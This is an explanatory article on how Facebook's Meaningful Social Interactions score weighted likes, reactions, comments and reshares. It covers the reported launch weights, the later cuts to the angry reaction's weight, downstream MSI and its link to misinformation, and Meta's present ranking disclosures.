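# How Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions score weighted likes, comments and reshares

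## What was the MSI score for, and how do we know about it?

Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI, is a weighted count of the likes, emoji reactions, comments and reshares that people give one another's posts on Facebook. At the end of 2017, Facebook adopted the count as a goal for News Feed (called Feed since 2022), its main scrolling page of posts, which it orders separately for each user. The new ordering began in January 2018. A like earned one point and most other actions earned more, up to 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook announced the change but not the points, which became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal began a series of articles on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

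### How predictions become an order

News Feed has far more posts to choose from than anyone will read, more than a thousand per user per day according to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), Facebook's own account of its ranking. The software first gathers whatever the user's friends, groups and Pages (the public profiles of businesses, publishers and celebrities) have shared since the last login. It adds older posts the user never saw, and posts the user saw but friends have since begun discussing. After some checks for harmful material, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Heavier models then score each post separately and sort them, and a last pass breaks up runs of the same kind of post, such as consecutive videos.

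The scoring step is where the points matter. For each post, separate models estimate how likely this viewer is to like it, to comment on it, to reshare it and so on. The estimates can pull in different directions. In the example that Lada and colleagues give, a user named Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To put one above the other, Facebook needs an exchange rate between likes and comments. The general formula is

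score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this viewer takes it)

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change which post Juan sees first. Suppose he has a 20% chance of liking the video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, and a 10% chance of liking the article and a 4% chance of commenting on it. If a comment counts as two likes, the video scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22 and the article scores 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.18, so the video goes first. If a comment counts as 30 likes, the video scores 0.50 and the article scores 1.30, so the article goes first. The article ranks higher whenever a comment is worth more than about 3.3 likes.

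Weighted sums of this kind are standard in the industry. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a platform's core ranking is typically a linear combination of predicted actions, though the full system often has hundreds of further terms. The paper also explains that platforms want weights that keep users coming back over the long run, but there is no agreed way to estimate them, so choosing them requires judgement. Estimates from observational data are more precise than those from experiments, but unobserved differences between users and sessions bias them.

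The fullest public reconstruction of the MSI formula is in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He takes the weighted sum above and adjusts it by the viewer's closeness to the person who posted. The adjustment puzzled him, because a model with enough data on a viewer should learn whether they prefer friends to brands without a factor set by hand. His explanation is that Facebook was deliberately favouring friends and family, even where this reduced engagement somewhat in the short term. He calls the formula his "best understanding", pieced together from company statements and Haugen's documents.

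### A goal metric and a ranking score

Facebook used these points in two ways. The first was as a goal metric, which counts interactions that have already happened so that a team can judge whether a product change succeeded. Engineers give a changed News Feed to a random sample of users, add up the points for every like and comment that follows, and compare the total with that of a control group. The second was as a ranking score, a forecast computed for one post and one viewer before the viewer has done anything, which determines how high the post appears.

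The evidence for the first use is strong. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the September 2021 Journal article that revealed the points, describes them as a system for measuring the success of the new formula. In a note of 21 December 2017, employees wrote that News Feed had "decided to goal on meaningful interactions in November" and listed the metric's final weights for the first half of 2018. Metz quoted the note in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, published by CNN Business a month after the Journal article. The metric also influenced launch decisions. In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a team that he would not launch its proposed ranking change if it reduced MSI materially.

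There is also good evidence that the ranking algorithm itself used similar weights. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reports that from 2017 the algorithm treated an emoji reaction as five times more valuable than a like. The MSI metric used the same ratio at launch. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released internal papers through the news site Gizmodo. One is a launch notice about using "p(anger)", apparently the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to limit how far such reactions moved posts.

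It is less clear how closely the two sets of weights matched. If they were identical and the predictions were accurate, the posts with the highest scores would be the ones likely to draw the most MSI points from that viewer. But the live system also included the integrity checks, the rules on variety and a term for the interactions a post might draw after a reshare. The metric was also narrower in scope than the feed. Just Security's summary of a complaint that Haugen filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines MSI as all interactions between two different users. A reply to someone's comment on a publisher's post fits that definition, but a like on the post itself does not obviously fit, even though the feed still had to rank the post. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz prints the metric's weights beside those in the ranking code. A change to the metric therefore shows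 what Facebook wanted more of, but is only indirect evidence of what people saw.

### Why Facebook changed the goal

Facebook's public reason for the score was users' well-being. In December 2017 the company said in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post on research into social media and health, that it wanted the site to be a place for "meaningful interactions with your friends and family". On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research that passive viewing, notably of video, did less for people's well-being than contact with others, and warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall.

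The same day, Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how this would work. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. Users would see more posts from friends and family and, because space in the feed is limited, fewer from Pages. Pages whose posts people rarely reacted to or commented on stood to lose the most.

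Facebook also had an internal reason for creating MSI. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the number of original posts by users had been falling for years. Hagey and Horwitz found internal memos in which staff worried that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the spread of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. According to the December 2017 note, staff built the first version of MSI in just over a month.

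The well-being argument was not simply a pretext. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also made a business case: people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But Facebook did not say in its announcement that engagement was already falling, or that it expected the new goal to help.

Facebook has since played down the size of the change. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She was right about which signals the ranking used, since Mosseri listed the same ones in 2018 as already in use. Facebook had also been setting weights by hand since well before then. According to Narayanan, around 2010 it ordered the feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the viewer's closeness to the poster with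 a manual weight for the type of item and lowered a post's score as it aged.

The update's effects are harder to reconcile with the spokeswoman's phrase. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined the ranking changes of June 2016, January 2018 and January 2021, and found that the 2018 update changed the make-up of users' feeds the most. It also affected publishers. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore showing that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. Both findings concern the whole update, including the general cut to posts from Pages, so neither isolates the effect of the points.

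### What happened to usage

By the company's own measures, MSI worked, at least for a year. In tests run in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily, the figure management watched most closely. According to a research note of 6 November 2019, which Metz describes, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" over 2018 as a whole, both worldwide and in the United States and Canada. Daily users, revenue, interactions between users and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds all rose.

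That last item seems to conflict with the Journal's account, in which time spent on the platform fell in the August tests. The most likely explanation is that one figure covers time on News Feed and the other covers time on all of Facebook. News Feed takes up most of the time people spend on Facebook, but total time could still fall while feed time rose if users scrolled the feed for longer and watched fewer videos elsewhere on the site. The periods also differ, since one figure comes from a single round of tests and the other from a full year. This is a guess, because neither article gives the size of the change or says how Facebook measured it.

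A better-known figure adds to the confusion but has no bearing on the tests of August 2018. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that it had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. Executives put the cut at about 5% on Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*. It came from showing fewer viral videos, before MSI launched.

The gains were uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that reliance on MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India, and that it could regain them by relying less on the metric and recommending more video. By the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of the two. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits to the app) and that better ranking of public content would do more. Heavier use also did not mean that users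 were happier. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many people told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse.

### Where the documents came from

Nearly everything above that Facebook did not announce itself comes from the large collection of internal material that Haugen, a member of its Civic Integrity team, took when she left the company. The Journal used it first, in its Facebook Files series. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) published the eight complaints that the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid had filed for her, one of which dealt with MSI. The complaints were meant to persuade a regulator that Facebook had misled investors, so they are best read as one side's case. Later that month, a consortium of 17 US news organisations published many more reports, after obtaining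 the redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers gave to Congress. That set runs to more than ten thousand pages, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

Readers could check little of this until Gizmodo began publishing the papers. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents in the cache, which they reviewed and redacted with a panel of outside experts. Their release of 2 May 2022 contained 37 documents on ranking, including parts two, four and five of an internal series titled "The Meaningful Social Interactions Metric Revisited". Gizmodo withheld parts one and three because they contained sensitive information about Meta, Facebook's parent company. Since October 2023, a separate archive at Harvard, FBarchive, has been open to anyone who registers. The Global Investigative Journalism Network describes it as roughly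 20,000 images and more than 800 documents.

Many of these items are screenshots of staff talking to one another on Workplace, the company's internal discussion board, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. A dated note with a table of weights shows what a team had settled on that day, and a memo warning of harm shows that at least some employees knew of it. These documents are weaker evidence of what Facebook then did, because a post about "planned" changes does not prove that the changes shipped on time or in that form. One employee's memo is not company policy, and colleagues often disagreed in the comments underneath. Results usually reach the public as a sentence in a news article, without the sample size or margin of error.

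A single employee, whose job was to work on harms, gathered the papers, so complaints about the ranking may be better represented than the routine work of running it. Narayanan found few documents from after early 2020 and could not tell whether Facebook made any major changes to the weights after that. The company's spokeswoman would say only that the formula is "continually updated and refined".

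## How many points did each action earn, and who decided?

The launch weights come from the staff note of 21 December 2017. Its title was apparently "The story of deriving Meaningful Social Interactions metric weights", the name that Piccardi and Saveski (2025), in *Social Media Feed Ranking Algorithms*, give for an internal memo of that month. These are the values as journalists have reported them:

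| Action | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad", "angry") | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Very short comment | 15 (less certain) |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. "So sorry for your loss" and "You are a complete idiot" would both qualify and earn 30 points each, while "Congratulations!" would be too short. The reported figure of 15 points for very short comments appears in neither Metz's article nor Hagey and Horwitz's.

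The two articles also give different points for event replies. Metz gives a single value of 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for an RSVP and five for a "reply to an invite". The note may have listed several kinds of reply, or one of the articles may have used an earlier draft of the scale. Metz's figure is easier to date because it comes from a list labelled as the final weights for the first half of 2018. The discrepancy matters little because event replies play no part in the later disputes over MSI.

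Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on the relationship between the two people. The factor was 0.5 if they belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Neither article gives the factor for friends. If it was 1, a stranger's like was worth 0.3 points and a stranger's significant comment was worth 9, more than a friend's emoji reaction.

These two sets of numbers were most of what engineers could still adjust by hand. EdgeRank's manual weights for types of item were gone, and the prediction models now learned from each user's behaviour whether they preferred, say, photos or events, as Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

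### What the weights do to two posts

Suppose post A gets 200 likes, and post B gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments, all from friends of the person who posted. A earns 200 points. B earns 20 + (10 × 5) + (10 × 30) = 370, from a fifth as many actions. If an angry reaction is worth nothing, B still earns 320. B outscores A because of its ten comments, which earn the same points whether or not they are friendly.

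The relationship multiplier can reverse this result. If the ten commenters are strangers to the person who posted, their comments earn 90 points instead of 300, and B drops to 160, behind A. If they are fellow members of a group, the comments earn 150 and B stays narrowly ahead, with 220. Without the 50 points from its angry reactions, though, B would fall to 170 and lose. The weight on "angry" therefore made the most difference when scores were close and on posts with few comments.

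If the ranking used the metric's weights, a predicted 2% chance of a significant comment would add 0.6 to a post's score, compared with 0.1 for a predicted 10% chance of a like.

### How staff arrived at the numbers

The News Feed team had about a month to choose the weights, and used surveys, experiments and data Facebook already held. Metz describes a process with "the sheen of statistical rigor" that also involved trial and error and human judgement.

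In the surveys, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Staff used the answers to compare close friends with acquaintances, and comments with shares. People cared more about who the other person was than about the kind of interaction, so staff adjusted the relationship multipliers.

The survey answers about reshares match the final table less closely. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a bare reshare earned five times as much as a like, and a reshare with five words added earned as much as a significant comment. Staff evidently did not convert the survey answers directly into points.

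In the experiments, Facebook arranged for some posts to get slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to estimate how many additional original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions on their earlier ones. The weights therefore reflected, at least in part, how well each kind of feedback encouraged the people who received it to post again. This was sensible to measure because Facebook's users were writing fewer original posts every year. But the 30-to-1 ratio doesn't show that people considered a comment 30 times as meaningful as a like.

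Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited. The note does not mention asking users about the content of posts or what commenters might write. This is a serious gap, because the formula gave most of its points to comments. Someone who receives ten insults may well post again, if only to answer them, and if success is measured by later posts, that would be counted as a success.

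Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, objected to the amount of testing. He said a change this large called for "thousands of different ways of testing it". Facebook's spokeswoman said the company had run three tests before launch, each applying the scale at a different strength to a subset of users. Zuckerman also doubted that one scale could suit every country, since people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a way to keep up with friends.

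### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

Facebook introduced the five emoji reactions in 2016. It said publicly that they would all count "a little more" than a like, according to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Washington Post's article on the weights. Facebook did not say that they would count five times as much.

Before MSI launched, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the fivefold weight would give News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). The employee contrasted a post about buying a coffee, which might get a few likes from friends, with one about a political figure punching another, which would get angry faces and so spread further. A colleague answered that this was possible. Facebook kept the weight, then lowered it in stages over the next three years.

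The last column below shows how a post with 60 likes and 40 angry reactions would have scored at each stage. For comparison, a post with 100 likes earns 100 points at every stage.

| Period | "Angry" | Other reactions | 60 likes and 40 "angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 | 5 | 260 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 220 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | Probably 1.5 | 120 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | "Love" 2, others 1 to 2 | 60 |

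The second row is uncertain because the accounts conflict. Techdirt says Facebook lowered only "angry" to four points in 2018 and left the other reactions at five. But according to an internal note of 11 December 2019, which Metz describes, all reactions still had the same weight. Another researcher wrote that month that an angry reaction counted four times as much as a like. If both employees were right, every reaction was worth four points by then. Alternatively, one may have been describing the goal metric and the other the ranking score.

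By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's report on the Post's article. A study in November 2019 found the same pattern for "haha" and "wow" reactions on posts about politics and health. These correlations show which kinds of posts got the extra points, but not how much further the points made those posts spread.

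Users also meant different things by the same emoji. According to the December 2019 note, people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on posts that were not jokes. The angry face was ambiguous everywhere. Zuckerberg had suggested using it to express dislike, though doing so would have given the post five points.

Even so, proposals to weight the emotions differently failed at first. In January 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions together. When a researcher asked why the weights were still equal, a colleague replied that "the voice of caution won out" and that the company was wary of passing judgement on emotions. Others had argued, according to Techdirt, that anger is a "core human emotion" which can also drive protests against autocratic governments. That is a good reason not to suppress angry posts, but a weaker reason to give them a bonus, as a positive weight did.

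By 2019, Facebook was also demoting posts that drew an unusual share of angry reactions, but it applied the demotion after calculating the score. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab, and halving a score like that still leaves the post at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". Lowering the weight of angry reactions avoids this problem because it changes how the score is calculated.

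In the second half of 2020, data scientists decided, with input from the communications department, to cut the weight of "angry" to zero. A planning document records that staff consulted the department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". The final proposal, dated 31 July, chose zero. According to Metz, an employee announced on 15 September that the change would take effect around 1 October.

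Reports disagree about the other reactions in that revision. Techdirt, summarising the Post, lists "love" and "sad" at two points and "haha" and "wow" at 1.5. Another news account of the internal announcement lists "love" and "care" at two, and "wow", "haha" and "sorry" (apparently the internal name for "sad") at one. The second list is probably closer to what Facebook approved, because it includes "care", which the company had added that April. The weight of "sad" can't be settled without the original table.

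"Haha" kept a positive weight in either version, even though Facebook researchers had reported in July 2020 that the more "haha" reactions a political post received, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy, important or good for their community. "Haha" was also the most common reaction on political posts.

Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Activity on the site did not suffer, and Nieman Lab concludes that there had been no trade-off. However, Nieman Lab gives no effect sizes, and Facebook planned several other changes to the metric for the same date, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the angry reaction's new weight.

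### Did the formula favour anger?

The Post headlined its article "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". Techdirt objects that the headline misleads readers, because "love" also earned five points. The Post mentioned the equal weights in its opening, but Techdirt thinks it moved on so quickly that many readers would think Facebook had singled out anger for promotion.

The weekly totals in the Post's article support the objection. Users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At the launch weights, likes would earn 63 billion points, "love" 55 billion and "angry" about 2.1 billion. Angry reactions would supply under 2% of the points from these three sources, and an even smaller share with comments included. Across Facebook, the fivefold weight mainly rewarded posts that drew "love" reactions.

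But totals for the whole site don't show the effect on particular posts, which is what the employee asked about. Angry reactions were rare and concentrated on a minority of posts, and the 2019 findings suggest that harmful posts were over-represented among them. On a post where 40 of 100 responses are angry faces, the launch weights more than double the score. The low total and the concentration would also explain the results of the zero weight, since removing 2% of the points might not affect how much people use Facebook but could noticeably lower the ranking of posts that depended on them.

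Techdirt also complains that the Post buried how quickly Facebook adjusted the policy, but the dates don't show a quick adjustment. The first cut, in 2018, removed one point of five, and the angry reaction kept counting for about two more years. Nobody has produced evidence that Facebook set out to favour anger, so Techdirt is right about the design, though the employee correctly identified a likely effect of it.

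### Which comments stopped counting

Comments earned far more points than reactions, so the other changes planned for October 2020 may have mattered as much. Metz reports that Facebook intended "to make MSI capture more useful interactions", partly by no longer counting deleted comments and comments of a single character.

This was one of several attempts to refine what the metric counted. The papers that Cameron and colleagues released include a plan to exclude engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting. In another document, staff discuss whether a sticker posted as a comment should earn fewer points. A third describes how staff used a survey about individual comments to evaluate changes to MSI. By then Facebook was asking about what people wrote to each other, which Burrell had found missing from the research in 2017.

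A filter based on length is easy to get round. In the discussion under the September announcement, employees were already worrying about people who posted photos and offered a discount code for commenting "OK" or "Yes", which would pass the filter because both words are longer than one character.

### What Meta discloses now

Meta now publishes a long description of how it ranks posts from the friends, Pages and groups a user follows. The system has more than 100 prediction models. Meta sorts the ones it uses most into three categories by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable to the viewer, and lists them alphabetically within each category.

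The top group includes a descendant of MSI. This measure is the likelihood that the viewer will "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of liking, reacting, commenting, sharing and spending time on it. Time spent did not earn points in 2018. The second group includes separate predictions for a like, a comment, a reaction and an RSVP, as well as whether the viewer will find the post worth their time.

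These lists don't include weights, and neither does Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a shorter description that the company updated in June 2026. It gives examples of the data behind each prediction, such as how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. A single table like the one from 2017 might no longer describe the system. Meta says the influence of each prediction varies with the person and the post, so a like can count for more from someone who often uses the button.

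Meta discloses that it now reduces a post's distribution when it predicts that the viewer will react with "angry", hide the post or report it. The size of these reductions is not public.

Companies can publish such numbers, as Twitter did when it released code in 2023. The code gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, according to Piccardi and Saveski. That 27-to-1 ratio is close to the 30 to 1 that Facebook chose for significant comments. Twitter gave a weight of −74 to a predicted request to see less of a tweet or its author, and −369 to a predicted report.

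## How did downstream MSI reward posts likely to be reshared?

When Facebook scored a post for a particular viewer, it rewarded the post for what that viewer was likely to do. Downstream MSI added a reward based on how many comments and further reshares the post was likely to draw if the viewer reshared it. According to Hagey and Horwitz, people were more likely to see a post if the algorithm predicted that it would keep attracting comments and shares along a chain of reshares.

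Downstream MSI was separate from the 5 or 30 points for the reshare itself, which depended only on whether the viewer shared the post. The downstream value also depended on who saw the post next and how they responded. Facebook computed it with a separate model, which employees could switch off without changing the other weights. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post about a planned test, calls it "Downstream Share MSI".

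### A worked example

The exact formula is not public. A plausible reconstruction, for illustration only, is

downstream value = chance that this viewer reshares the post × points expected from later viewers

Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of resharing a post, 200 people would see the reshare, and each of them has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment, worth 30 points. If the viewer reshares the post, those 200 people would produce an expected 200 × 0.01 × 30 = 60 points. Multiplying by the 1% chance of a reshare gives a downstream value of 0.6 points. That is six times the value of a 10% chance of a like, and 12 times the direct value of a 1% chance of a reshare without added text.

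A bonus of this size can rank a post higher even if the viewer would not enjoy it. The table compares a friend's holiday photo with an alarming health claim, again with invented probabilities.

| Part of the score | Holiday photo | Health claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like (1 point) | 40% chance: 0.40 | 2% chance: 0.02 |
| Significant comment (30 points) | 1% chance: 0.30 | 0.2% chance: 0.06 |
| Reshare without text (5 points) | 0% chance: 0 | 1% chance: 0.05 |
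| Score without downstream MSI | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Downstream value | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The health claim ranks above the photo, even though the viewer is 20 times as likely to like the photo and five times as likely to comment on it. About 82% of the health claim's score comes from predicted interactions by people who have not seen it yet.

Two hundred later viewers is a reasonable assumption. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median US adult on Facebook had 273 friends in 2020, and later viewers can reshare the post to friends of their own. The result depends more on the relationship multiplier. If Facebook treated the later commenters as strangers and applied the factor of 0.3, the downstream value would fall to 0.18 and the photo would easily score higher. But someone who comments on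 a reshare is often a friend of the person who reshared it, and it is unclear which relationship Facebook counted.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, the same post would score higher for a viewer with a large, talkative audience than for one with few friends, so Facebook would first show posts likely to be reshared to the people best placed to spread them. The bonus could also apply again at every step of the reshare chain, because the software scores the post afresh for each later viewer.

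### Deep reshares and misinformation

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook counts a reshare as depth one and a reshare of a reshare as depth two. He warned that harmful content could go viral, "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". He also warned that publishers and political operatives said they were relying more on negativity because the ranking now favoured reshares.

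Facebook's research that year found that misinformation was more common among posts that had been reshared repeatedly. Kantrowitz (2021) reported the results in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook’s Own Research*, and the trade publication Social Media Today quotes them at length. A photo or link seen as a reshare of a reshare was four times as likely to be misinformation as a typical photo or link. After a few more reshares, it was five to ten times as likely, and for deep reshares in India the figure was 20 times. Views after two reshares made up 38% of all views of misinformation in link posts and 65% in photo posts. By comparison, about 20% of views of posts from Pages came at a reshare depth of two or more.

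If the fourfold figure holds for links alone, deep reshares made up about a tenth of all link views but 38% of the views of link misinformation. Most deep reshares could still have been harmless. If one in a thousand typical views were misinformation, about four in a thousand views of deep reshares would be. Facebook has said that it limits deep reshares sparingly because a limit affects harmless posts as well as harmful ones.

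These figures suggest that blocking every deep reshare would remove at most about 38% of views of link misinformation and 65% of views of photo misinformation, and less if people found the same material another way. Removing downstream MSI is milder, because a post only loses its bonus and people can still reshare it as often as they like. Internal documents describe the component as "contributing hugely to misinfo", but the figures on depth cannot show how much misinformation it caused, because people may share false and startling claims more often regardless of ranking.

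### What the 2020 election data add

González-Bailón and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, studied about one billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the start of February 2021, using far better data than outsiders usually get. For the 12.1 million posts with 100 or more reshares, they could reconstruct the whole "diffusion tree", which records who reshared from whom. About 114,000 of these trees began with posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

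The researchers used structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in a tree, to distinguish a broadcast from a chain. If nine people reshare directly from the original poster, each is one step from the poster and two from each of the others, so the average is 1.8. In a tree of 99 reshares that ran 12 steps deep, the average was 7.7.

Misinformation trees were deeper and more viral in this sense than other trees of the same size. Pages started most of the large trees, but individual users started 89% of those rated false, and fewer than 1% of users were responsible for most of the misinformation. These results fit Facebook's internal finding that misinformation depended on chains, while Pages could reach people without them.

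The study found that misinformation spread more slowly than other material, gathered fewer reshares at each step and usually ended up with fewer views. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, 24.4% of all Page posts reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of false posts from users. Still, the 2019 warning was about Facebook's response time, and reshare trees of every kind grew most in their first 24 hours. According to Time, fact-checkers could take hours or even days to flag a post.

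The researchers' preferred explanation for the long chains is moderation. Facebook reduced the reach of Pages after two false posts in 90 days and of Groups after three, but did not penalise individual users as heavily. They think misinformation therefore spread through individual users instead. They could not prove this because they had no period without the policy for comparison and could count only the false posts that fact-checkers had caught.

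The study's data begin in July 2020, after Facebook had removed downstream MSI from the ranking of civic and health posts. Long chains of political misinformation still formed, so downstream MSI cannot have been their only cause. The study was not designed to show how much longer the chains would have been with it.

### The 2020 removal and the meeting with Zuckerberg

Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020, after reducing it in early tests helped limit the spread of false content. The reported forecast was that the change would cut civic misinformation by 30% to 50%, but Hagey and Horwitz give no measured result. The documents that Cameron and colleagues released include a launch notice titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", which suggests that Facebook used another signal instead.

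That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to a test, but not to a launch if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

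This condition was difficult to meet because downstream MSI was a forecast of future interactions, and MSI was a count of interactions. If the forecast was reasonably accurate, ranking without it would almost certainly lower the count. The proposal could pass only if the loss was small or if viral posts were crowding out other posts that people would have discussed. Stepanov's memo, as reported, does not include the size of the loss her team expected or the size Zuckerberg would have considered material.

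Time, which also saw documents about the meeting, reports that Zuckerberg approved several other proposals from the team, including "personalized demotions", which rank posts lower for particular users based on their own feedback. A plan to reduce the reach of Pages that built an audience by reposting already viral material did less well. Such Pages accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation from Pages but only 19% of all Page views. Employees told Zuckerberg that acting against them would not reduce visits or likes, though some researchers thought it might reduce MSI.

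After hearing his feedback, the employees "deprioritized" the plan in favour of work with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Time that researchers did pursue the idea, initially found no significant effect, and were free to continue. There is direct evidence that MSI hindered the wider downstream change, but not that it stopped the plan for these Pages.

### The Big Levers experiment

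Facebook could remove the bonus by subject only if it could tell what a post was about. It used a classifier, a model that labels posts automatically, and any political post the classifier missed kept its downstream value. This was a serious weakness in the countries Facebook considered most at risk of violence, where the civic classifier missed many posts. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Facebook also had no misinformation classifiers in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, and no hate speech classifier in Ethiopia.

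The team working on societal violence therefore proposed changes that would apply to every post, whatever its content. The Big Levers experiment was to compare three:

- a "speed limit" on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- a demotion for reshares at a depth of two or more
- the removal of downstream MSI from the ranking of all content

Employees considered such measures easier to defend than judgements about individual posts, because the measures changed how things went viral in general. They also wrote that in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, these measures had caught more of the content that could lead to violence than any others they had tried. But they intended the measures only for crises.

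The test was to run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. It covered 4% of users, with 3% split among three test groups and 1% in a control group. This allowed the team to test each measure alone, but not the combinations it also hoped to learn about. The outcomes included misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and the number of visits, so the test could have measured the trade-off that concerned Zuckerberg.

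In the comments, a colleague noted that the evidence linking depth to harm came from the United States and asked whether the same was true elsewhere. The reply was that the depth demotion was already running in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had reduced inflammatory content there. It added that there was some analysis for India and Indonesia, and that the experiment would provide firmer data. The post is an announcement, so it contains no results. It proposes extending the civic and health launch, so it must have been written after that launch.

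The measures differ in what they are likely to catch. The election study found that misinformation in the United States travelled deep but slowly, which would favour limiting depth over limiting speed. Inflammatory posts in a crisis may behave differently. There is some evidence that cutting reshares works. A 2020 experiment that removed them from users' feeds reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a research centre at New York University. WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, limited message forwarding and reported 70% fewer "highly forwarded" messages, though that figure doesn't measure how many of them were false.

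### Political posts since 2021

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely a viewer was to comment on or share a political post. This affected the direct predictions as well as the downstream one. A political post with the same probabilities as the health claim in the example above would score 0.73 under the original rules and 0.13 without downstream MSI. If Facebook ignored predicted comments and reshares completely, the post would score 0.02, based only on the chance of a like.

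Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had been making much the same argument since 2019, but accepting it was not Facebook's only reason for the change. The company was also trying to show people less politics altogether, after user surveys and criticism following the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

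*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a later series of measures that lowered the priority of news and civic content. Critics called these measures a "War on News" and worried that people who saw less news would know less and be easier to mislead. Facebook also removed its bonus for virality in the same period. That change does not have to reduce the amount of news in a feed, but its effects are difficult to separate from those of the other measures.

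In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would bring back civic content and treat political posts from the people and Pages a user follows more like any other post. Meta would rank them using explicit signals, such as likes, and implicit ones, such as which posts a person views. He did not say whether predicted comments and reshares would regain their old influence, or whether downstream MSI would return.

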